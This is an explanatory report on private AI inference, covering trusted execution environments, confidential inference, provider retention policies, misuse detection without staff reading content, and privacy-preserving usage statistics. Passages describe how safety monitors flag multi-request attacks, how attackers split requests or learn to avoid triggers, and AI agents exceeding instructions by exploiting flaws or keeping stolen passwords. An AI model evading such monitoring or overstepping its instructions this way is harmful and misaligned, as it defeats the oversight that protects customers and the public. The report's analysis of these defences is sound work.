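Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, runs on servers with Apple's own chips and handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 for features on its Pixel phones, using its own AI chips. Both discard the text after answering, as Meta's system does. The table compares all three with Confer.

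| System | What the device checks | What outsiders can inspect | What the company can still see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Incognito Chat | AMD hardware, server software, and hashes of the model and its instructions | The programs, but not the model or its instructions | That an account used the feature; sometimes the IP address; web searches |
| Confer | The processor and server software | Source code, which anyone can compile and compare with the server's hash | The account and when it is in use |
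| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple's server hardware and software | The software of every production release, and source code for some parts | Approximate size of a request, the feature used and the time taken |
| Google Private AI Compute | Google's server hardware and software | At launch, mainly an audit that Google commissioned | That an authorised device made a request |

WhatsApp can see that someone opened Incognito Chat but not what they wrote, according to ChatAI's *WhatsApp's New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately*. Knowing that someone opened it reveals little as long as people use it for all sorts of questions. If most people opened it only for embarrassing problems, the nurse's use of it would suggest that the nurse had one.

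Confer and Apple give outsiders the most to check. Confer's approach is particularly useful because a researcher can build the program from its source code and confirm that its hash matches the server's. Trail of Bits found that outsiders couldn't do this with Meta's server images, and has since said that Meta has made progress but full reproducibility remains difficult. When researchers can't reproduce a program this way, they have to work out what the finished version does, which is much slower than reading its source code.

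Meta's system has an advantage over Apple's because Meta doesn't sign its own attestation. Meta runs the server, but AMD makes the processor that signs the report, so forging one would normally require AMD's help or a stolen key. Apple designs the chip, writes the software and signs the attestation itself. Researchers can check the software Apple publishes, but they have to take Apple's word that the chip accurately reports which software it is running.

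None of this shows that the model will treat the user well. Meta doesn't let outsiders see its models or system prompts, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. Hashes of both appear in the log, so a researcher could see that Meta had changed the instructions but not how. The nurse's phone could confirm that nobody was reading her chat, but she wouldn't know whether the model had a hidden instruction to keep her talking.

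### When the model is also a secret

Meta owns both the model and the servers behind Incognito Chat, but often one company owns the model and another owns the servers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) examines a case with three parties, none of which fully trusts the others. Suppose a hospital uses Claude on Amazon's cloud. The hospital wants to hide its patients' data from both companies. Anthropic wants to prevent anyone else from copying Claude's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, because a thief could use them to run Claude. Amazon wants to assure both the hospital and Anthropic that it can't read the data or the weights.

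A TEE can protect both secrets if only approved software can get the keys. Amazon stores the encrypted weights, and a separate key service holds the key. When the TEE starts, it sends the key service an attestation that includes a temporary public key. If the hash matches approved software, the key service encrypts the weights' key so that only this TEE can use it. The hospital's device makes a similar check before it sends a patient's data. On the server, both secrets are then readable only inside the TEE.

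The program in the TEE can read everything, so all three parties need to be sure it leaks nothing. Anthropic could build it with code that copies patients' data, or Amazon could build it with code that copies the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting each party inspect the source code. Each can then compile it and check that the result is identical to the program on the server.

The key service is another weak point. If it runs on the same cloud as the model, Amazon could technically use it to decrypt the weights, and so could an intruder who took over Anthropic's administrator account and changed the rules. Anthropic could run the key service itself, but it would have to build it securely and protect its connection to the cloud. The rules also need regular updates, because if they still allow an old program with a known flaw, an attacker can run it and exploit the flaw to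 steal the weights.

Confidential inference can protect a model's weights without protecting the user's data. In one design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the weights stay secret, but the cloud company decrypts the user's text before passing it to the TEE and so can read it. A hospital that buys "confidential inference" should therefore ask whether it protects patients' data or only the weights, and from whom.

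The same kind of key release might also allow private memory. The nurse's phone could encrypt her memories and let the key service release the key only to approved software. A TEE could then update her profile overnight without letting the company read it. But the company must not be able to change the release rules without her agreement, or it could approve a program that copies the profile. Christakis and Swire treat private memory as an open question for Meta, whose system carries nothing over between sessions.

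### What the protection costs

For large models, the TEE itself slows the answer very little. Biderman, Narayan and Ré explain in *Mind the Trust Gap* that the GPU calculates about as fast as usual, but the server has to encrypt all data passing between the main processor and the GPU. A larger model does more calculation per transfer, so encryption takes up a smaller share of the total time.

The Stanford prototype ran models with and without protection on an Nvidia H100, a GPU that supports confidential computing. With four to 16 simultaneous requests, protection slowed a model with 3 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) by about 28.5% and one with 8 billion by 4.6%. Averaged over different loads, a model with 32 billion parameters handled only 0.3% fewer requests per second with protection. For long prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the word fragments that models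 process, protection added just under 1% to that model's response time.

Attestation added between two and six seconds at the start of each chat. The nurse would notice this far more than the encryption, since a 1% slowdown adds only a tenth of a second to a ten-second answer. An app could hide some of the delay by running attestation while she types.

These results may not apply to the largest models, which can have trillions of parameters and need many GPUs. Biderman and colleagues also found that the overhead rose considerably with 32 or more requests at once, which is common in bulk processing. Since the prototype ran on Microsoft's closed software, its users still had to trust Microsoft.

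Forgetting everything also costs computing time, because Meta doesn't cache the model's work from one request to the next. If a conversation has n exchanges of L words each, the total number of words the servers process is roughly:

L × n(n + 1)/2

Over 20 exchanges of 200 words, the servers process 42,000 words, compared with 4,000 if they could reuse all their earlier work. The difference in cost is smaller, because reading text takes much less computing than writing it, but privacy still adds more than the TEE's 1% to the cost of a long conversation. A provider could reduce this cost by caching the work inside the TEE for a few minutes, but it would then hold the user's text slightly longer.

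Fully homomorphic encryption would avoid the need for a TEE, because it lets a server calculate on encrypted text without decrypting it. The server's owner could fully control the hardware and still learn nothing from the text. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that it wasn't mature enough for AI at the necessary scale. It has improved since, but Cachemir, a method published in 2026, still needs just under 100 seconds on a GPU to produce one token with an 8-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a 200-token answer would take more than five hours.

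### How the protection can fail

Most of the serious weaknesses auditors found in Meta's system were in how Meta had used the TEE, and Meta could fix them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) lists 28 issues, eight of them severe. Meta fully fixed 16 before launch and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were minor.

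One severe flaw was that the server loaded some settings after the processor had computed the software's hash. A dishonest employee could have used those settings to load code that copied every message, and the attestation would still have looked correct. The attestation report also originally contained no random number from the phone, so an attacker who once stole a TEE's keys could have kept reusing its old report indefinitely on a fake server anywhere.

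Trail of Bits concluded that a TEE can support private AI but that other companies are likely to make similar mistakes. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar examined a deployed service whose attestation didn't cover the model's weights or the software that ran the model. The service's settings also allowed error logs that might expose parts of failed requests. The attestation was real but proved much less than a customer would expect from "private inference".

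Physical attacks are harder to fix because they target the hardware. Since late 2025, researchers have shown that someone with access to a server can place an inexpensive device between the processor and its memory and extract secrets from TEEs made by AMD and Intel. In some cases these secrets included the keys that sign attestations, which an attacker could use to make an unprotected computer look like a genuine TEE. Meta publishes a list of the processors it has authorised, so a key stolen from someone else's server shouldn't work, though one stolen from Meta's own servers still might.

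The company that the TEE is supposed to shut out runs the data centre, so it is in the best position to carry out a physical attack. Meta relies partly on its own guards and access controls to prevent such an attack. A TEE therefore protects the nurse much better from a curious employee, a remote hacker or a demand for stored records than from a determined effort by the whole company. Such an effort would still need several people, any of whom could expose it, while reading an ordinary chat log may take one employee a few seconds.

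Some attacks don't touch the hardware. In a side-channel attack, the attacker works out a secret from indirect signs such as timing, memory use or message size. Meta acknowledges that AMD's TEE isn't designed to stop certain side-channel attacks. Trail of Bits also found that Meta's system didn't hide the length of the model's answers. If refusals were always one sentence long, for example, somebody watching the encrypted traffic could guess which requests the model had refused.

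GPUs have further gaps. According to Meta, the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory or the fast links between several H100s. Meta argues that these links are too fast to tap easily and that nobody sells equipment for doing so. That is weaker protection than encryption, because somebody could build the equipment. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt the links.

A user also has to trust the chip makers. If AMD secretly signed a certificate for a fake processor, the nurse's phone would accept it. Meta treats such cooperation with its hardware suppliers as something its system cannot prevent. AMD has no obvious reason to want her chats, so trusting AMD is probably safer than trusting a company that sells advertising. But a government could pressure a chip maker as well as a provider.

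Meta could also get around the TEE through the WhatsApp app, since it writes the app that checks the attestation. An update could skip the check or send a copy of the question somewhere else. Researchers can study the app, so Meta would risk being caught if it sent that update to everyone. A version sent only to the nurse would be harder to find, because the public log covers the servers' software and not the app on her phone.

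### Text that has to leave

A TEE can't protect text that leaves it. If the nurse asks Incognito Chat about treatment programmes near her, the model may need to search the web. It then writes a search query and sends it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company. Meta doesn't attach her identity to the query, and she can see the exact query or turn searching off.

Meta limits each query to 100 characters and allows up to five per message, which could still reveal a great deal. "How can I stop drinking before shifts without the hospital finding out?" has 71 characters, so her whole question would fit in one query. Meta designed the model to include only what a search needs, but outsiders can't read the instructions it follows to do this. A careless change to those instructions could make the model copy more of her words into its searches, even if every server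 still passed attestation.

Agents make this problem bigger. An agent that books the nurse a place on a programme has to send the clinic her details, and the clinic has to be able to read them. A commenter in a discussion of *The future of Siri* points out that even perfect homomorphic encryption wouldn't help here, because it gives no stronger guarantees than a perfect TEE. An app could show the nurse each message before sending it and ask for her approval, but she would soon tire of approving dozens a day.

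### What nobody can look up later

Meta's staff can't review an Incognito Chat unless the user reports it. Automated filters can still make the model refuse a dangerous request inside the TEE, but no employee sees the request or can refer it to the police. Human reviewers would therefore see neither a case like the one in Tumbler Ridge nor a novelist's violent draft.

WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, told the BBC that many people want answers to personal questions but feel uncomfortable sharing the information with a company, according to eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private*. In the same article, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, worried about accountability. If the model gives the nurse dangerous advice about alcohol withdrawal, which can be fatal, the company won't have a copy of the answer, and she may not either, because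 the messages disappear by default.

WhatsApp users can keep some evidence by turning on reports that record what they sent to the private system, what it answered and which software was running. The reports are off by default, so they help only if the user turned them on before something went wrong. They include signatures that help to verify the software, but Meta's list of their contents doesn't include a signature on the answer itself. Meta could therefore argue that the nurse had edited the answer.

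The TEE could solve this by signing each answer together with the question and the software version. The nurse could then prove to a regulator what the model had told her, or show the whole conversation when appealing a ban, without Meta keeping a copy. But if the police seized her phone, a signed conversation would be stronger evidence against her, so she should be able to decide whether to save it.

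Secrecy can also protect the company. Christakis and Swire point out that lawsuits over chatbots often depend on what the provider knew, and a provider that can't read conversations has fewer records for a court to find. Injured users could still argue that the company should have foreseen the danger when it designed the model, but they would have to rely more on tests of the model and less on evidence that the company had ignored warnings in its own logs.

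The greatest loss is the ability to search old conversations for a failure that nobody recognised at the time, as Anthropic did with its test runs and contractor chats. If Meta had kept a copy of an old version of its model, it could run that version on questions similar to those in a complaint. This might reproduce the failure, but it wouldn't show how many people had received the same bad answer or who needed a warning.

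A company that offers both private and ordinary chats can still study the ordinary ones. But people will probably choose private chats to discuss addiction, illness and debt, where bad advice can do the most harm. The ordinary chats will then include too few conversations about these subjects, and a model could look safe in them while giving dangerous answers to people like the nurse.

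## Detecting misuse without the company's staff reading the content

Sealed hardware leaves a provider with no conversations to search. As a compromise, the provider can keep conversations for a few weeks, let software search them for misuse, and prevent its staff from opening them. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed over whether this was good enough for their strongest models. By November, both were offering it to business customers.

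### The dispute over 30 days

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of prompts and responses on its strongest models, which were then Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), including those that used Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. An organisation could turn retention on in one workspace, use Fable there, and keep ZDR everywhere else. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored.

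By default, none of Anthropic's staff can read the stored text. If the automated systems flag a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and Anthropic records each access in a log that reviewers can't alter. The company deletes the text after 30 days unless the systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Eligible customers can also add their own encryption keys.

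Anthropic's main reason for retention was that some attacks can be seen only in a pattern of requests. Its August risk report, quoted by Axios, described retention as "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives another reason. Intruders had used credentials stolen from business customers, and this is hard to spot without normal traffic to compare it with.

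Many customers could not accept the rule. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft had restricted its own staff's use of them. A company can try to justify keeping such data for 30 days under the GDPR, so Willing's claim that storing it violates the regulation is too strong. Contracts and professional rules were probably the bigger obstacle. A bank that lets another company hold its data may have to notify all its customers and amend its contracts. Only certain people may see a law firm's privileged papers or a drug company's safety reports, so these firms might be unable to let even one approved reviewer at Anthropic read them.

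On August 19 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing. The company agreed with Anthropic that some risks show up only across several conversations, but argued that software could look for them without giving OpenAI's staff access to the text. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers, and the Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

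Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. An investigator who can read the text may recognise a new kind of attack or clear an innocent user, but if a rule allowing this drives hospitals and banks to other models, it no longer protects them.

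Anthropic changed course on September 1, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It had designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators classify as important to the global financial system. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero data retention.

This concession is hard to reconcile with the claim that retention was essential. Anthropic did limit the risk. It says that the arrangement covers only customers' own internal business applications, that the classifiers that check each request still run, and that it can withdraw the arrangement if someone misuses it. It may have accepted a few months of extra risk in return for a lasting solution. But if Anthropic could trust these customers without stored logs in September, the case for requiring logs from the same customers in June was weaker than it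 had suggested.

Both companies also had commercial reasons for what they did. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

OpenAI began rolling out its system on September 22, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consulting firm Convective. OpenAI has since published the white paper it promised in August. Anthropic opened a public beta of its own system in November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). The 30-day rule remains the default for everyone else, and Anthropic applied it to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

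### How the two systems work

Suppose a hospital runs its staff chatbot on an OpenAI model, with ZDR and Private Safety Processing. A nurse asks a question, the model answers, and a classifier checks the exchange. According to Convective, if the classifier refers the exchange for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the hospital's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the hospital must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index entry that points to the record but no copy of it. If the hospital has turned on its own encryption key, OpenAI can't decrypt the record with its key alone.

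Software then looks for patterns across related exchanges. If it finds one, the hospital receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives a safety signal with only the category and severity. OpenAI can use the signal to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff can open images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, but they can't open the text unless the hospital shares it.

After written notice, OpenAI can also move a customer from ZDR to Private Retention, a weaker arrangement in which OpenAI stores the encrypted logs itself. The names are similar, but a hospital that has promised its patients that no outside company stores their data could keep that promise only under ZDR.

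Anthropic's system stores prompts and responses in the customer's cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for signs of cyberattacks, stolen credentials and work on biological weapons. They also look for agents that exceed their instructions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. Pogorelec's example of what the scan should catch is an operation against about 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen passwords between sessions.

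When the software finds a possible threat, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can feed these cases into its usual monitoring tools and look up the conversations in its own storage. No one at Anthropic reviews the text. If the hospital uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the scan, and the data stays within that company's systems.

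| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | With Anthropic or the cloud company | In the customer's storage | In the customer's storage |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | OpenAI and, if it opts in, the customer | The customer |
| Who runs the scan | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic or the cloud company |
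| Who receives the alert | Anthropic | The customer; OpenAI gets the category and severity | The customer |
| Who may read the evidence | Approved reviewers, after a flag | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it | The customer |

The last column describes Anthropic's system with all its parts turned on. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a hospital that has signed up still needs to check which ones it is using. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the hospital pays its cloud company for the storage.

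OpenAI's system appears to save less text than Anthropic's, because it stores only referred or sampled exchanges. That reduces what a court or a thief could obtain from the hospital, but it may also make a slow attack harder to detect. Suppose 20 of an attacker's requests would together reveal a plan, none looks bad enough for the classifier to refer, and the detector needs at least three of them. If the system samples 5% of exchanges, the chance that it stores three or more is about 8%. At 25%, the chance is 91%. The sampling rate therefore matters as much as the retention period, and a customer should ask what it is.

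### One thief and one subpoena

Two examples, a stolen key and a lawsuit, show what these arrangements change in practice. Suppose someone steals the key to the hospital's chatbot account and spends ten days using it to plan a break-in at a medical supplier, splitting the work into requests that look like ordinary security questions.

Suppose also that an injured patient sues the nurse, and the patient's lawyer subpoenas both the provider and the hospital for the nurse's conversations with the chatbot. US law often lets a provider refuse to give a private litigant the text, but the table covers the case where a court enforces both subpoenas. In this case, the hospital saves conversations only where the design requires it.

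| Design | What happens to the thief | What the provider can hand over | What the hospital can hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logs | The provider can link the requests, read them and warn the hospital | The nurse's text, until someone deletes it | Anything it can export from its account |
| ZDR with single-request checks | Probably escapes, unless one request looks bad by itself | Account details, safety scores and, with some providers, flagged text | Nothing |
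| 30-day retention | Software can link the requests, and an approved reviewer can read them | The nurse's text for 30 days, or longer if flagged | Nothing |
| Customer-held logs with automated scanning | Software can link the requests, and the hospital investigates | Account details and any safety signals | The nurse's text, if it is still in storage |
| Fully sealed enclave | Probably escapes, unless one request looks bad by itself | Account details and times of use | Nothing |

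Customer-held logs work particularly well against stolen keys. A reviewer at Anthropic who sees questions about a supplier's network can't easily tell whether the hospital has hired someone to test the network. The hospital's security team can find out with a phone call and cancel the key within minutes. The team also has good reason to act, because the thief is spending the hospital's money and using its name.

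The thief's chances of going undetected in a sealed enclave depend on how the company builds it. The software inside could keep an encrypted checklist of what each account has asked for and send an alert when those requests look like an attack. This would detect patterns almost as well as customer-held logs, without giving the hospital any text to hand over. However, the company would have to protect the checklist between sessions and let the alert leave the enclave, and either could leak information.

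Metadata may also expose the thief in any of the five designs, for example if the hospital's requests suddenly arrive from another country at night. Some sealed systems use anonymous routing, which would remove part of this evidence.

Customer-held storage keeps the nurse's words from the provider, but the patient's lawyer can subpoena them from the hospital instead. The hospital would also have an encrypted copy of conversations that nobody would have saved under plain ZDR. Gogia similarly argues that, for businesses, zero retention moves the work of investigating to the customer rather than removing it.

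Spreading the text among customers makes bulk demands much harder. The newspapers suing OpenAI could obtain 20 million conversations because one company held them all. If 10,000 businesses each held their own, a litigant would have to pursue them one at a time, and most could object that they had nothing to do with the case. A thief would also have to target each business separately, though some would protect their storage badly.

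### When the customer is the abuser

Both systems depend on the customer to investigate, which is a serious weakness if the customer is causing the harm. If the platform that gave scientists access to Claude from unsupported countries had used Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, for example, its operator would have received the alert about dangerous virus research and could have ignored it or learned from it how to avoid triggering another.

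OpenAI's system handles this case better, because OpenAI would receive a signal that the account had triggered a severe biological alert and could suspend it without reading any of the content. Anthropic relies more on keeping such customers out, by offering its system only to eligible organisations. Its classifiers can still block dangerous requests as they arrive. They blocked the virus work in the real case, but they are much less likely to stop an attack that a customer has split into harmless-looking parts.

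Anthropic could close most of this gap without regaining access to the text. For alerts about ordinary fraud or a stolen key, it could give the customer a few days to resolve the alert and receive the category and severity only if the customer did nothing. For alerts about biological weapons, it could receive this information immediately. Customers would lose some privacy, but far less than under the 30-day rule.

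A dishonest customer could also delete the evidence, since it controls the storage. OpenAI's index might reveal this, because an entry pointing to a missing record would suggest that someone had deleted the record early. OpenAI could then ask for an explanation or withdraw ZDR.

Honest customers may be too busy to check their alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. Suppose the software wrongly flags one user in 1,000 each week and each alert takes half an hour to check. False alarms would take a hospital with 5,000 staff two and a half hours a week. They would take a bank with 200,000 staff 100 hours, more than two full-time employees work in a week. If a small company with no security team lets its alerts pile up, there may be nobody else to notice a real attack.

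### Appealing against a label

Suppose OpenAI suspends the hospital's account over a severe cybersecurity alert, and the hospital explains that it had hired a firm to test its network. OpenAI has only the label, so the hospital can either share the conversations or ask OpenAI to believe its explanation without seeing them.

Sharing the records may be easy for a software company and impossible for a law firm. The customer could remove names and send only the exchanges behind the alert, but a reviewer would then have to trust that the customer hadn't also removed the worst parts. If the provider's index held a fingerprint of each record, made when the system first stored the record, the provider could confirm that an unedited exchange was genuine. If the customer can't show the text to any AI company, an outside reviewer with the right legal clearance could read it and report only whether the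 alert was justified.

Anthropic's system avoids some of these disputes because the customer reviews alerts first and can dismiss false alarms. This helps the hospital more than the nurse. If the software flags her questions about sedatives, her employer's security team can open the conversation, and neither company's published description gives her a right to see the alert or respond to it.

### The safety signal as a record

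A category and a severity level reveal much less than a conversation, but they can still expose someone. Suppose a provider stores the label "self-harm, high" with the nurse's user number and the date. Anyone who could link that number to her would learn something very private without reading her words. If the label were attached only to the hospital's account, which thousands of people share, it would reveal almost nothing about her. Providers should therefore attach labels to the organisation wherever that gives enough information to act, and let the organisation work out who was involved.

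Anthropic may keep safety scores for years after the hospital's copy of a conversation has expired, and by then nobody can check whether the scores were right.

It is unclear whether the US government would need a warrant to obtain a label such as "self-harm, high", as it generally does for the contents of a communication. Federal law defines contents broadly enough to include information about a message's meaning, and the label describes what someone wrote, so a provider could reasonably insist on a warrant. But a prosecutor could argue that the label is the company's own data about an account. Companies could reduce the risk of disclosure without a warrant now by promising to treat these labels as content.

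Another risk is that staff who can't read the conversations may still be able to choose what the labeling software looks for. It may search for malware and biological weapons today, but a government could press the company to add a category for people planning a protest, or for nurses who mention drinking at work. Each alert would then reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question about private text, and 20 such answers can distinguish about a million possibilities.

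Besides a promise that no person will read its data, a customer therefore needs a fixed list of detection categories, notice before the provider changes them, and the right to refuse a change. This is difficult because a provider has to update its detector as attackers adapt, and a customer can't easily tell a better malware detector from a broader search. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists software updates, appeals and incident handling among the unsolved problems of such systems.

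### What outsiders can check

A customer can verify some of this itself by looking at the records in its storage and at its access logs, which should show when the provider's software opened those records. It can't see whether the provider made another copy while the model was answering, because the model normally works on readable text on machines the customer doesn't control. Experts can look for flaws in the design described in OpenAI's white paper, but the paper can't prove which software is running. Gogia considers the approach entirely feasible and thinks the hard part is verification.

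Customers could test whether the detector works more easily than whether their content stays private. The hospital's security team could, with the provider's permission, imitate a thief and see whether an alert arrived. If the software caught all of 30 realistic attacks, the hospital could be 95% confident that the software misses fewer than about 10% of attacks like those. A group of banks could combine their tests and publish the results, and other buyers would learn more from these than from the endorsements that accompanied Anthropic's announcement.

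Confidential inference should give outsiders stronger evidence, because attestation identifies the software. OpenAI announced on November 25 that it had begun testing a version called Private Inference with a small group of business customers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). But smaller companies that already sell this kind of service had a bad month.

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI providers, disconnected three of them after HD Moore's test with planted secrets. One was apparently Phala, which sells only inference that runs in trusted execution environments (TEEs). The breached Phala server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed this protection, and the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE.

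At another company, NEAR AI, an attacker ran malicious code between November 6 and 8 through software inside the TEE. A control function in that software had no password, and a second flaw let outside requests reach it. Users would not have learned of the problem from the attestation, because the flawed program was the one the company had approved.

People outside NEAR AI had come close to preventing the attack. The company teemoon, which makes an app for the service, had published reviews of the service's software and pointed out the missing password in August, but it missed the two flaws that made the missing password matter. Separately, four volunteer reviews, including Miller's, failed to find a weakness in the encryption of a service called Venice that could have let an insider read the model's answers.

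Outsiders could find and explain these flaws partly because the code was public, which is rarely true of an ordinary provider's servers, so the failures don't show that sealed systems are worse than ordinary ones. But they do show that public code may still not be inspected thoroughly. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, from 2025, and of no private inference provider that pays outsiders to report flaws in it.

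### Why consumers are left out

Neither business system covers the nurse when she uses ChatGPT or Claude at home, where each company's usual rules still apply.

The reason for this is practical as well as commercial. A business has a security team that can investigate an employee or an intruder. A person with a private account has no such team, so an alert about her would go either to the provider or to her. If she were planning an attack, an alert sent to her would only warn her to be more careful.

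Some parts of the business systems would still work for consumers. A provider could encrypt the nurse's stored chats with a key on her phone, let software check each message as it arrived, and record only the category and severity of any dangerous message. If it suspended her account, she could unlock the relevant conversation to appeal. To detect misuse that spans several days, the provider could keep a short checklist for each kind, inside sealed hardware if possible, and delete it after 30 days.

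This would not work for every threat, because a reviewer deciding whether to call the police needs to read what the user wrote. The provider could save the text of a conversation from the moment the software detected a specific threat to someone's life. Staff would then have access to a few thousand conversations instead of all of them, but they would lack the earlier messages that might have explained the threat.

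### Counting conversations without reading them

Providers also want to know what people generally use their models for and which kinds of misuse are growing. They can learn much of this from totals. *Clio* (2024), by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a tool for doing so.

A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and a description. The system discards groups with too few people, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. An analyst might then learn that several thousand people had asked for help with alcohol, without seeing what any of them wrote.

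The researchers tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is accurate enough to identify common uses, but an error of a few percent could easily hide a rare one.

Clio has also helped Anthropic find abuse, such as a network of accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines. None of the prompts looked harmful by itself. Staff need to know which accounts belong to such a network before they can act on it, so Anthropic lets a small number of authorised employees trace the results of safety searches back to accounts. The same tool can therefore produce anonymous statistics or a list of suspected accounts, depending on who has access.

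Even the anonymous version can leak private information. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) used artificial medical chats to test an attack on a system like Clio. The attacker knew the target's basic characteristics and one symptom, and submitted chats written so that the system would group them with the target's. The group's description then revealed the target's medical history in 39% of cases. The minimum group size did not protect the target, because the attacker had supplied the other members.

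Differential privacy gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on a model noticing every private detail. It adds random noise so that no result becomes much more or less likely because of one person's data. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any possible set of results S:

P(result in S from D) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S from D′)

The protection is stronger when the number ε (epsilon) is smaller. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the nurse's chats are among those counted. The published result can raise that estimate to at most 52.5% if ε is 0.1, or at most 73% if ε is 1.

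The noise has little effect on large totals. If each person counts once and ε is 0.1, a standard method keeps the error within 30 people 95% of the time. A provider could report that about 10,000 people had asked about alcohol and usually be within 0.3% of the true number. But if five people were developing a weapon, the noise would hide them. Better engineering could not fix this, because a result that reliably revealed one attacker would also reveal an innocent user, such as a nurse.

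Repeated reports weaken the guarantee. If a provider published a weekly total with ε at 0.1 and the nurse could be in every one, the simplest calculation is to add the ε values, which gives 5.2 over a year. In the worst case, someone who began with a 50% suspicion could end up more than 99% certain. A company that advertises differential privacy should therefore publish its total ε for the year, not just the figure for one report.

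Written summaries are harder to protect than counts because a single unusual word can identify someone. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system similar to Clio that adds noise when it groups conversations and chooses keywords. A model then writes each summary from the keywords, without access to the conversations. In the researchers' tests, the system resisted a privacy attack better than a version without noise, but this kind of protection tends to remove the unusual details that would help a safety team recognise a new threat.

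When customers hold the logs, providers can't see that the same attack is affecting many of them, but noisy totals could still show this. Suppose 1,000 businesses use such a system and 40 of them receive an alert for the same new kind of attack in one week. Each would see only its own case. If the businesses' systems reported a combined total with ε at 1 for each business, the provider would normally learn the number affected to within three. It could then warn all 1,000 customers and ask whether any of those affected would share an example, without knowing in advance which they were.

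## Whose interests the design should serve

Better engineering can reduce the conflict between privacy and safety but won't remove it. When the nurse tells ChatGPT that she drinks before shifts, she wants help and secrecy. Her patients want somebody to stop her from working drunk. OpenAI wants to keep her as a customer and stay out of court. A record of her words could serve any of them, so the system's designers have to decide whose interests come first.

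### What an assistant owes the person who confides in it

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has made the best-known argument for putting the user first. He bases it on the duties of a fiduciary, someone legally entrusted with managing something valuable for another person. A fiduciary must act with care and must not use what they manage against its owner. In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, Balkin (2014) pointed out that doctors, lawyers and accountants have such duties over their clients' information. He proposed similar duties for some online services, even if they promise nothing in their terms of service. The duties would vary with how much people depend on the service, so a search engine would owe less than a psychotherapist does.

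TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* quotes the law professor Nita Farahany: "Your doctor has a fiduciary duty to you. ChatGPT doesn't." Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that this duty could arise without a contract. An assistant's design expresses attention and concern, which invites people to rely on it. In Lange's view, the company has therefore undertaken to act on their behalf, even if its terms say otherwise. By this reasoning, a company already owes the duty to someone who has used its general-purpose assistant for months and told it about her life.

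Lange's duty of loyalty is strict. A trustee who invests a fund's money in a business she profits from breaks the duty even if the investment succeeds. Likewise, a company that designs its assistant to keep the nurse talking because that earns money would wrong her even if the advice were good.

The main critics are two other law professors, David Pozen and Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), they feared that the idea would make people complacent about the power of large platforms. Their summary of the article, *Symposium*, uses Facebook as its example. Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, and its revenue comes from advertisers, so what is good for users is often bad for the business. Facebook doesn't need personal data to connect friends, whereas a doctor needs a patient's secrets to treat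 her. And more than two-thirds of Facebook's users didn't know that it classified their interests, so they could hardly have consented.

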